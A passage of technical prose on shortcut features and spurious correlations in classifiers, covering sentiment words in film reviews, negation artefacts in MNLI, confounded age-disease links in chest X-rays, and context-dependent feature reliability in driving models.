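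Film reviews gave the opposite result. Words such as "excellent" and "stupid" predicted the label well, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. The researchers explain that these words are what the task is about, so the method should find no shortcuts. This doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would apply to insults. A more likely explanation is that the edited reviews had to remain positive or negative, so they still contained plenty of other evidence for the label.

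Negation in NLI is both an artefact and a legitimate cue. In MNLI, 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions. A classifier that predicts "contradiction" just because the hypothesis contains "never" is using an artefact. But a classifier that ignored "never" could not tell "The shop is never open" from "The shop is open". Only the legitimate use depends on the premise, so a hypothesis-only model is a reasonable biased model here.

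A paired test cannot show whether a link between age and disease is real or comes from how the data were collected. Imagine two collections of chest X-rays in which 60% of patients over 60 have pneumonia, compared with 20% of younger ones. In the first, older people in the area do get pneumonia more often. In the second, the researchers took most of their healthy X-rays from check-ups of young employees. If the images are otherwise alike, an age-only model will make the same predictions for both collections, and so will a standard model, so every paired measure will be identical. Yet a classifier for the first area should use age, while one trained on the second collection will raise false alarms about healthy older people.

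The two cases differ in how people collected the data, and the X-rays and labels don't contain that information. An auditor has to get it from the people who built the collection, or compare the link between age and disease in the dataset with figures for the patients on whom doctors will use the classifier.

Whether a model should rely on a feature can also vary within one dataset. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that can observe the speed of a car in the next lane. If that car brakes at a pedestrian crossing, someone may be stepping out, so the self-driving car should stop too. Elsewhere the other car may only be turning left, and braking suddenly could cause a collision. Similarly, the background of a photograph is misleading when the object is clear but helpful when the object is partly hidden.

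They argue that a method will fail in such cases if it makes a model ignore a feature everywhere or lets the model use it everywhere. They instead ask people, for a small share of the training examples, which features should matter, because the data don't contain that judgement. One model learns to predict from the input which features should matter, and another learns to make the final prediction without being affected by the rest. They report gains of about 15% in simulated control tasks, 6% in image classification and 5% on real driving data.

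A single measure of reliance is misleading when a feature is reliable only in some contexts. Suppose one driving model gives full weight to the next car's speed at crossings and none elsewhere, while another gives it half weight everywhere. If half the examples are at crossings, both models may appear to rely on it about equally, although only the first behaves correctly. Running the paired test separately on examples at crossings and examples elsewhere would distinguish them, if someone has recorded where each example took place.
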